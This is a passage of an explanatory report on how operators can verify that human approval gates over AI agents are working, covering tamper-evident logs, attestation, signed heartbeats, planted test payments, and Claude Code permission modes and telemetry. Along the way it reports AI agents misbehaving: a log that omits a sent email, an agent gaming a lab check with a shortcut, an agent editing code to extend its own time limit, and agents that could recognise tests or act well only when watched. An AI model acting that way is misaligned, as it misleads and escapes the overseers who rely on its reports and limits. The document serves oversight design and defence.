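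Few developers have used Android Protected Confirmation. Johnson, in *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a note on a change to Android's code, proposed phasing it out because phone makers found it expensive to maintain and app developers hadn't adopted it. A later change, OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, undid this as an "inadvertent partial deprecation", but gives no evidence that the costs had fallen. A company that wants a protected path may have to choose phones for its approvers that support the feature.

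### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Anyone who can edit the log that an auditor relies on can change what the auditor finds. A common remedy is to chain the entries together with a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each entry gets a fingerprint that also covers the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If somebody alters entry 40, h₄₀ and every later fingerprint change. But a person who controls the log can recompute them all, so every evening the company sends the latest fingerprint to its auditor, who keeps it. From then on, nobody can change, remove or insert an earlier entry without producing a mismatch with the auditor's copy. Entries added since the last evening can still be changed undetected, and sending the fingerprint every hour would shorten that period.

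The chain proves that the log hasn't changed since a certain time, but not that the entries were true or complete when they were written. In an example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent sends four emails but its log records only three, so chaining the log would only have preserved the omission. The mail gateway, which another team runs, shows all four.

Missing log entries are easier to notice when entries are due at regular intervals. If the gate's status goes into the log once a minute, an hour without entries shows that nobody can confirm what the status was during that hour.

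### Attestation

None of this establishes which program is running on the gate's computer. Attestation addresses this with a signed report, rooted in protected hardware, of what software a machine has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general structure of attestation.

When the gate's computer starts, a small program in read-only memory takes a fingerprint of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the operating system, which can do it for the gate's software. This way, normally no program takes its own fingerprint. Whatever takes a fingerprint must also be isolated, so that the software being fingerprinted can't tamper with it. The computer signs the fingerprints and sends them to a verifier, which compares them with the values for approved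 versions and passes the result to whoever relies on the machine.

Under this procedure, the relying party's default is not to trust that the machine is in order. The same principle applies to a gate in an unknown state.

A valid report proves that the computer loaded the approved version of the gate's software. Several things remain open:

- The approved version may contain the fault.
- A colleague can raise the limit to €1 million without changing the program, so the report will look the same unless it also covers settings.
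- An attacker may have altered the program in memory after it started.
- Payments may reach the bank by another route.
- Nobody may be looking at the requests.

No fingerprint of software can settle the last point, because a finance manager asleep at her desk doesn't change the program.

Someone could also present an old report. To prevent this, the verifier can send a random number that the machine must include in the report before signing it. This proves that the machine signed after receiving the number. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in the report may have been collected long before, for example at start-up, and that the signer is responsible for keeping them fresh. In May 2026 the IETF was still working out some practical details, and its draft *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) allows either the verifier or the relying party to check the number.

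### A signed heartbeat for the approval gate

The same random number can make the invoice company's heartbeat hard to fake. Anyone on the network could record a plain "engaged" message and play it back after switching the gate off. A better version works like this:

1. Once a minute, the display picks a fresh random number, N, and sends it to the gate.
2. The gate looks up the limit that its payment check is using at that moment and tests whether it can deliver a request to the finance manager.
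3. It replies with Sign(N, name of the gate, limit, state), using a key that the agent can't use.
4. The display checks that the signature is valid, that N is the number it just sent, that the name is right, that the limit is €5,000 and that the state is "engaged".
5. If any check fails, or no reply arrives within five seconds, the display shows the gate as disengaged and sounds an alert.

A recorded reply fails because it contains an old number, but this protection works only if the numbers are long enough that they rarely repeat. With four digits there are 10,000 possible numbers, so someone who recorded a week of replies could answer nearly two in three new ones. With 128 random bits, ten years of recordings would give them a chance of less than one in 10³¹ of having a valid answer to each new number.

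The reply also needs the gate's name, because without it a reply from an engaged gate in the test environment could be accepted as coming from a broken one in the live system, if both used the same key. The reply includes the limit to reveal a bypass. The gate must read the limit its check is using, because the settings page may show a different one, and a secure reply could then report the wrong limit.

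If the gate fails just after replying, the display can stay wrongly green for up to 65 seconds, because it may not send its next number for 60 seconds and then waits five more for a reply. A person can tolerate that delay, but an agent may send dozens of payments in the meantime. The payment software should therefore run the same check on the gate before each large payment and release the payment only if it receives a valid reply. Birkholz and colleagues describe a comparable device, a timer in protected hardware that restarts a computer unless the timer keeps receiving fresh evidence of the computer's health.

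Treating a missing reply as disengagement produces false alarms. A display that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so if the network loses one reply in 10,000, the display will sound a false alert about once a week. If it tries once more before sounding the alert, a false alarm takes two losses in a row, which would happen less than once a century if losses were independent. Network faults often last longer than five seconds, so the real improvement would be smaller. The display can also give the reason for the alert, since people would investigate "no reply" and "limit is €1 million" in different places.

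The remaining weak point is the display itself. The timer that turns a stale icon grey will deal with a frozen screen, provided it runs separately from the display's program. An attacker who has taken over the display can make it show green without checking the gate, and only another device, such as the manager's phone, would reveal this.

### A payment that the gate must hold

A signature proves who sent a message, but a working gate can sign "engaged" while a fault further along lets payments through. So the company also needs to test the gate with an invoice payable to itself, as described earlier. Once a day, at a random time, a separate program adds a test invoice for slightly more than €5,000 to the incoming invoices.

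For the gate to pass, a request must reach the finance manager, and the bank must show no payment before she decides. The test needs both conditions because a crashed gate may also hold the payment, but no request will arrive. She then rejects the invoice, and the bank must still show no payment.

The test invoice has to look ordinary, so the company should vary the amount and the supplier's name. If the agent or a tampered gate could recognise the test invoice, it could handle that one correctly and still let real invoices through.

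The test is also the only check here that gives any evidence of whether the person is paying attention. If she approves an invoice with an obvious error, such as a supplier the company has never dealt with, she probably isn't reading the requests. The evidence is weak, because one such invoice a day is a small sample and people who know about the test may look for the planted error instead of for fraud.

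| Fault | Signed heartbeat | Attestation | Daily test payment | Bank's list compared with approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate's software crashes | Caught in about a minute | Not reliably | Caught at the next test | Only if a large payment goes out |
| A colleague raises the limit | Caught in about a minute | Only if the report covers settings | Caught at the next test | After a large payment |
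| The gate is off and someone replays its old messages | Caught in about a minute | Caught if it uses a fresh number | Caught at the next test | After a large payment |
| Someone installs a false gate program that can use the key | Missed | Caught | Caught, unless the program recognises tests | After a large payment |
| The agent has another route to the bank | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the agent uses that route for the test | After a large payment |
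| The manager approves without reading | Missed | Missed | Sometimes, if the invoice has an error | Missed |

The test payment can find gate failures that the heartbeat misses. Suppose the gate fails once in ten years, the heartbeat reveals nine failures in ten, and a daily test payment finds the rest. The failures the heartbeat misses then stay hidden for half a day on average, which leaves the company without a working gate for about seven minutes a year. Four-hour repairs bring the total to about half an hour a year. With a yearly test, those failures would stay hidden for half a year on average, and the total would be about 1.8 days a year.

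For the agent's other route to the bank, the table shows only misses and detections that come after the money has gone. Monitoring can't fix that, so the company would need the rule at the bank that rejects large payments without the manager's signature.

### Why the agent's word is not evidence of approval

An agent that keeps a record of its work may write "Finance manager approved payment of €12,000 at 14:05". This isn't evidence that she approved it, because the agent can write that sentence whether or not she pressed a button. The agent may have misread an earlier step, as when the log in the pizza experiment listed an item that wasn't in the cart. It may have copied the words "already approved by the finance manager" that a fraudster had written in the invoice. It could also write the sentence to get the task finished.

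This matters even if the agent is honest. The company has an approval gate because it isn't willing to rely on the agent's judgment about large payments. If it accepts the agent's report as proof that someone approved, it is still relying on that judgment.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* treats the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, which writes its own records and may even sign them. A signature on these records confirms only which party wrote them. When the agent's own interface writes the confirmation, the log shows only that an event occurred in the interface and which account it was attributed to.

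A record from an independent system is better, but it must cover the fact being checked. The mail gateway's record can show that an email was sent, but not that anyone authorised it. To establish authorisation, the paper's example policy requires an earlier approval by the user that specifies the recipient and the fingerprint of the attachment. The invoice company could likewise require an approval that specifies the payee's account, the amount and the invoice. An approval for "the Miller invoice" would then not authorise payment to a different account.

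Approval has another weakness if the agent writes the request. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) warn that a person may be approving the agent's description of an action instead of the action itself. They propose a gateway between the agent and the outside world that converts the agent's call into a standard record of what the call will do. The gateway creates the request from that record, has the manager's phone sign the record's fingerprint, and carries out only the action in the stored record. What the agent writes about the payment then affects neither what she sees nor what happens.

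Pollishetty and Cargill audited ten systems for running agents and found none that produced an approval record a third party could verify. They relied on their reading of the systems' interfaces and were presenting their own product as the remedy, so another team should repeat the audit. Still, they are unlikely to have overlooked many such records.

The agent's statements can still be useful when they report a problem. If an agent reports that a payment went out without a request, or that its stop button doesn't seem to work, somebody should check, because checking takes little effort and the report may be true. Nobody should skip a check because the agent reports that all is well.

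### Who should see that the gate is off

The operator, the supervisor and the auditor all do work that depends on the gate's state. The agent itself and people outside the company are harder cases.

Showing outsiders when human control is off has advantages. A supplier whose bank details have changed could telephone before a payment went to a thief. Customers and regulators could put pressure on a company that leaves its gates off for weeks, and managers are less likely to leave them off if they know others can see. People near a car on a public road are at risk at that moment and have no other way to find out what is driving it.

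However, a fraudster could also see a public red light and know when to send his invoice. Birkholz and colleagues give the same warning about attestation, because a report that a device runs weak software helps attackers choose their target. Brocker and Checkoway consider it a very bad idea to let users switch off a camera light, but they see some merit in an exception for recovery software that photographs a laptop thief, since the light would alert the thief. But the school district's software had the same anti-theft feature, and officials photographed students with it.

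Secrecy also offers limited protection, because a fraudster can send an invoice for €5,001 and see whether the money arrives. Restricting the display therefore delays him by one attempt, but keeps honest suppliers uninformed throughout the outage.

An agent that can see that the gate is off could hold large payments until someone repairs it, as a good employee would. But an agent that behaves well only under supervision would learn when it is free to act, and if it can identify test payments, the tests lose their value. Hiding the gate's state from the agent doesn't work for long either, because the agent finds out as soon as a large payment goes through without a delay.

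For the invoice company, most of the conflict disappears if large payments stop whenever the approval gate is off, because a fraudster or an agent then gains nothing by knowing that it is off. The agent only needs to be told that a payment is waiting. The receipt sent to a supplier with each payment can show whether a person approved it, and after each quarter the auditor can publish how many hours the gate was off.

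When a system can't stop safely, it is harder to decide whether to show publicly that human control is off. The answer probably depends on whether the people being warned can act faster than someone who would exploit the information. A pedestrian who sees that nobody can stop a delivery robot can step out of its way at once, so the robot should show it. A supplier who sees a red light may not call until the next morning, while a fraudster watching for it can send an invoice within a minute, so a live public display would mostly help the fraudster.

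## AI agents in use: what their operators can see of the human control

Programmers work every day with agents that have the same kind of approval gate as the one at the imaginary invoice company. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. A setting called the permission mode determines whether it waits for approval first. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* listed six modes in November 2026, each with its own label in an on-screen status bar.

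| Label | What happens when the agent wants to run a risky command |
|---|---|
| Manual mode on | The command waits for the programmer |
| Accept edits on | File edits and simple file commands inside the project run, and most other commands wait |
| Plan mode on | The agent is supposed to propose changes without making them |
| Auto mode on | A second AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks the command |
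| Don't ask on | Claude Code refuses anything that would need approval |
| Bypass permissions on | The command runs, with a few exceptions such as deleting the home folder |

The label stays on the screen and is closer to the actual state than the settings are. A programmer can set a preferred mode in a settings file, but Claude Code ignores some of these settings. For example, if a project's own settings specify bypass mode, the session starts in manual mode, and a cloud session ignores the setting without any message. The file then holds the commanded state, while the screen shows the mode that Claude Code set.

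### What the label leaves out

Claude Code's plan mode has one label for two different states. Normally, Claude Code blocks edits until the programmer approves the plan. But in a terminal session where bypass mode is available, it only instructs the model not to edit, and any edit the model attempts goes through without an approval prompt. This can happen even if the programmer hasn't switched bypass mode on, because one start-up option only adds it to the available modes. The display fails Degani and Heymann's check because the programmer can safely look away in only one of the two states.

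The "manual mode on" label can also mislead. A programmer who is tired of approving the same command can write an allow rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. A rule for one test command does little harm, but a rule for every command that starts Python lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files, while the label is still "manual mode on". The equivalent in the invoice company would be a gate that holds every large payment except those marked "urgent".

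In auto mode, a limit can disappear without any visible sign. If the programmer tells the agent not to publish any code yet, the classifier blocks attempts to publish. But the classifier finds this instruction by rereading the conversation, and when a conversation grows too long, Claude Code shortens it and may drop the message. The programmer would still believe the limit was in force. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

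Programmers press Shift+Tab to step through the list of modes. If bypass and auto modes are both enabled, they pass through bypass on the way to auto. When the agent is waiting for approval of a plan, Shift+Tab also approves it. Someone who wanted to leave plan mode could easily start the work instead, the sort of slip that caused mode confusion in cockpits.

One start-up notice is much better because it shows a setting's effect as well as the setting itself. When an advanced option is set to remove the prompt before especially destructive deletions, Claude Code prints a line stating either that such commands can now run without a prompt or that the option has no effect in this session. According to the documentation, a missing line doesn't mean the prompt is on, because some programs that use Claude Code never display the line.

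### Defaults that outlast a session

A new Claude Code session takes its mode from a start-up option if one is given, otherwise from the settings, and otherwise from the built-in default. If a programmer saves bypass mode as a personal default, later sessions will therefore also start in it unless a start-up option overrides it. The first time, a dialog asks the programmer to accept responsibility for actions taken without checks. Claude Code saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions, so only the label then shows that bypass mode is on.

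Manual mode was the built-in default until August 2026, when Anthropic began moving its individual and team customers to auto mode. By November, auto mode was the default for terminal sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use the settings for US health data. In a terminal, a notice about the change appears once, at the top of the first affected session. In the VS Code editor, the notice stays until the programmer dismisses it, so someone who was looking elsewhere is less likely to miss it.

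In auto mode, a classifier operates the approval gate for most actions, so human approval is disengaged for those actions. The programmer can still interrupt the agent, which makes human control mostly corrective.

Auto mode treats doubt the way the car regulation does. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the programmer. Some destructive deletions also trigger a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers.

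### Agents that start other agents

A coding agent can hand parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, if the main agent is in bypass, accept-edits or auto mode, every sub-agent inherits that mode, and no setting can override it for an individual sub-agent. Anthropic warns that sub-agents may behave in a less constrained way than the main agent, and that bypass mode gives them full access without any approval.

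A programmer can nevertheless write a mode into the file that defines a sub-agent. If a team defines a reviewer to run in plan mode and someone starts it from a session in auto mode, Claude Code ignores the mode in the file. It also ignores the mode for sub-agents that come with a plug-in. According to Anthropic's page on sub-agents, a misspelled field name has no effect and produces no error message. An auditor who read only the definition files would therefore see the mode that was requested, which may not be the mode in effect.

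Companies that build their own products on Claude Code can install an approval step as a function in their program. A company can request that this function run every time for tools it adds itself. But Anthropic notes in its description of the order of checks that in auto, plan or bypass mode, Claude Code can approve the call before the function runs. The function would then work correctly but never run, and a test that only called it directly would still pass.

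### What a supervisor can see afterwards

The status bar is on the programmer's own screen, so a supervisor needs telemetry, a stream of records that the program sends to the company's monitoring system. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, somebody must switch telemetry on, and the records leave out the text of commands unless the company chooses to include it. Administrators can impose settings that programmers can't change. But if they fix only where the records are sent, and not which records are exported, a programmer can still turn off one kind of record.

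If the export fails, Claude Code reports the error in a debug log. An auditor who finds no records for an afternoon therefore can't tell from the monitoring system whether the agent was idle or the export failed. Applying the car regulation's rule about working recorders to agents would remove the ambiguity.

With telemetry on, the record of human control can be quite good. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) reports from a check of the documentation that permission decisions and mode changes can both be exported. An auditor could use the mode changes to work out how many hours the gate was off, and the decisions to see what happened to each action in that time.

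Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* lists three outcomes for an action by Cowork, its desktop agent: the user approved it, the user rejected it, or it started automatically under existing permissions. If the log recorded only "allowed", operators could not tell which actions a user had approved and which had started automatically. The feature is limited to team and enterprise plans, and an administrator has to set it up.

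According to Vaughan's blog post *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, records a decision before each tool call runs and a result afterwards. An auditor could search for results with no matching decision, just as the invoice company could compare the bank's list with its approvals.

| What someone looks at | Commanded or actual state |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's settings file | Commanded, and Claude Code may ignore it |
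| Claude Code's status bar | Actual mode of the main session, but not what allow rules let through |
| A sub-agent's definition file | Commanded, and the main agent's mode may replace it |
| Cowork's log of approvals | Actual outcome for each action |
| Codex's decision record | Actual decision for each action |

The logs are better evidence than the settings because they record events. But the software that runs the gate also writes the logs, so they aren't independent evidence.

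### How often people turn approval off

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give its agents. New users of Claude Code ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, with no manual approval, and experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The figures by experience exclude unattended runs and customers who signed up on or before 19 September 2025. Manual approval was the default, and Anthropic cautioned that part of the increase might simply be people setting up the product the way they like it.

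More figures followed in August, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026):

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |
| Users who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands (June 2026) | 49.5% |

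The 25% and the earlier 20% don't form a trend, because the 25% counts sessions that began in a particular mode and the 20% counts new users' sessions with no manual approval. The 62% counts people who did something at least once, so it doesn't imply that most sessions run without approval.

The allow rules may matter most for what "manual mode on" means. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for languages such as Python that have much the same effect. If these are shares of all active command-line users, nearly half have an approval gate that the agent could bypass with an ordinary script. If they are shares of only the people who wrote a rule, about a quarter do. Either way, a supervisor who assumed that everyone in manual mode had an approval gate would be wrong about many of them.

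Anthropic published these numbers to justify removing most prompts, and for most of the numbers it gives neither the number of users nor the period. The 97% approval rate is also weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad. Anthropic thinks most prompts were for safe, routine commands. The contrast with plans doesn't settle whether reviewers were careless, because people may reject a plan simply for not being what they wanted, which is seldom a reason to refuse a command that lists files.

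### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that avoids this problem, because the right answer was known. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage.

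Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The people blocked only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110.

With this many participants, chance could shift the result by only a couple of percentage points either way, much less than in the experiments with twelve or twenty pilots. A bigger concern is that the testers may not have behaved like people at work, because they weren't using their own code and had nothing to lose, like the role players in Schechter's experiment. Programmers doing their real jobs might catch considerably more than 13.6%. But fatigue would presumably affect them too, and the decline within a session is harder to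 attribute to the artificial setting than the average catch rate is.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, the accounts had opted in to data use, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

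The experiment matters for status displays because keeping the gate on helps much more when the person reviewing the invoices reads them. Suppose the invoice company's gate is off 5% of the time, and the finance manager catches 13.6% of fraudulent invoices when it is on, or 12.9% overall. A perfect display that let the company restore the gate instantly would raise the overall figure to 13.6%. If she caught 90% of the fraud that reached her, the same display would raise it from 85.5% to 90%.

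### Oversight in name only

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage outlasts fatigue, which is where most explanations of such results begin. People who delegate a task to an agent get less practice at it, and they need that practice to recognise a bad action. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". As the agent improves, people step in less often and become less ready to do so when it matters.

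The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The developer would then see approvals rise while users' review got worse. The loop is plausible, but this is a position paper that draws together research on automation and generative AI, and it doesn't report observing the loop in a deployed agent.

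Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, put more of the blame on design. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can see enough of what it is doing, and have real control over it. Without these, oversight becomes "nominal", and a pause button or an approval prompt gives only the appearance of supervision. OpenAI told users of ChatGPT's agent mode that they were "always in control" because they could interrupt it at any time, but Passi and Singh reply that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

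A supervisor may have access to a complete log and still not know what happened. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to produce an answer of two cities. Reading those messages would take about half an hour.

In their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, an agent passed a check despite using the wrong method. The researchers had asked it to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

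A display would have correctly shown the laboratory's automatic check as working, even though the check didn't cover the method. We can't tell from one laboratory how common this is, and the researchers there were testing agents, not approving their actions live. But the finance manager could make the same mistake by checking that the amount on an invoice looks reasonable without checking that the account belongs to the supplier.

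The laboratory's lead researcher had a quicker safeguard for another task, tracking the legs of walking flies. He plotted the left and right legs as two lines. The lines should alternate when a fly walks, so if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He learns more from a glance at the plot than he would from a long log, though he wouldn't see a label that was off by a single video frame.

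### Finding out whether anyone is reviewing

Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring the quality of oversight. The simplest measure is the time each decision takes. If the finance manager needs two minutes to compare an invoice with the order and the supplier's bank details, forty requests should take her about eighty minutes. If she gets through them in four minutes, she spends six seconds on each and can't be making the comparison. It is also a warning sign if decisions get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or if they take no longer when the agent's actions become more complicated.

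The time a reviewer spends on a request can be a misleading measure of how carefully they checked it. Reviewers get faster with experience, and someone who opens a request and then takes a break will record a long review time.

The refusal rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a reviewer checks forty large invoices a day and one in a thousand is fraudulent. If she were perfect, she would refuse about ten a year and none at all in nearly half of all months, so operators can't tell much about her attention from a month without refusals. Refusals might also fall because she is tired or because the agent has improved. Operators can learn more by also recording whether she opens the attached order or asks a question when the sum is large, since she has probably stopped reviewing if she no longer looks for information.

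Planted errors are the clearest test of a reviewer because the company knows what she should have done. Anthropic's experiment used this method with one case per person, and the daily test invoice with an obvious error uses it too.

A few planted errors can reveal that a reviewer is paying very little attention. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors will miss two planted ones in a row only about 1% of the time, while one who catches 13.6% will miss both about 75% of the time. Two misses in a row are therefore a good reason to give the reviewer a break or switch to another. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 90% of errors from one who catches 80% takes about 200 planted errors per reviewer, and few companies could plant that many without annoying their staff.

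All these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers may be tempted to use them in performance reviews. They also become less informative when people try to score well on them. A finance manager whose bonus depends on her decision time can leave each request on the screen for two minutes without reading it. It would be better to use the results to reduce the number of requests, since nobody can carefully review hundreds a day.

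The company should show these results separately from the condition of the gate, because a single light for both would hide which one had failed. If the display reads "Gate on, limit €5,000" next to "forty requests today, six seconds each, two planted errors missed", the supervisor can see that the gate is on but errors are getting through, which needs a different response from a call to the IT department.

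### Safeguards that people wrongly thought were on

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations dating back to April had reached real organisations. Isolation, which keeps a test away from real systems, is a related safeguard rather than a human control, because nobody uses it to approve, stop or watch anything. But people can be wrong in the same way about whether it is working. The isolation may have differed from what was intended for up to four months, or less if staff found the problem well before announcing it. Someone reading a configuration file may overlook a mistake in it. Before each evaluation, a program inside the test environment could check the isolation directly by trying to reach an outside address that should be blocked.

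Smaller gaps appear in Claude Code's documentation, in Anthropic's notes on how the product behaved before a particular version. The periods in this table are based on versions that testers and Soldani recorded on known dates.

| What someone had set | What could still happen | Anthropic changed it between |
|---|---|---|
| The company's monitoring system receives all telemetry | A programmer's own setting could send some records elsewhere | 17 July and 23 August 2026 |
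| A classifier reviews shell commands in auto mode | A broad allow rule let commands from one tool skip the review | 17 July and 23 August 2026 |
| No session in the organisation may use auto mode | A session already in auto mode kept it until the session ended | 26 August and 12 November 2026 |

In the third case, an administrator who had just turned auto mode off would have seen the new setting and might reasonably have assumed that it applied everywhere. But the setting showed only the commanded state, and a session left open overnight could have stayed in auto mode until the next day. Since the change, a running session leaves auto mode and displays a message when the setting reaches it.

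The notes come from the company that made the product, and they record what the software permitted, not whether it took anyone by surprise. In their review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) regard a company's own reports as good evidence that a feature exists and of the failures the company discloses. Such reports are weaker evidence of how often something fails, because they often lack complete totals and independent repetition.

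Outsiders find some of these gaps. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Use Incorrect Permissions* reported that certain sub-agents ran in the session's mode, although they were documented as running in a more restricted one. But any list of such cases leaves out safeguards that are off today and that nobody has tested. Anthropic describes three harmful actions that its classifier stopped inside the company, including an attempt to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload had failed. A similar action that the classifier allowed would be listed only if someone noticed the damage. The number of known cases may therefore rise because companies are looking harder, even while the safeguards improve.

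An agent can also open a gap by itself. Passi and Singh describe an agent that the company Sakana AI tested in 2024, which ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When an experiment took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Anyone who read only the original limit would have had the wrong figure. By default, Claude Code's classifier now blocks the agent from typing into Claude Code's own window, which would let it change its own permissions, and from starting another agent with approvals switched off. The classifier doesn't run in bypass mode, where nobody approves the agent's actions, so those sessions lack these protections.
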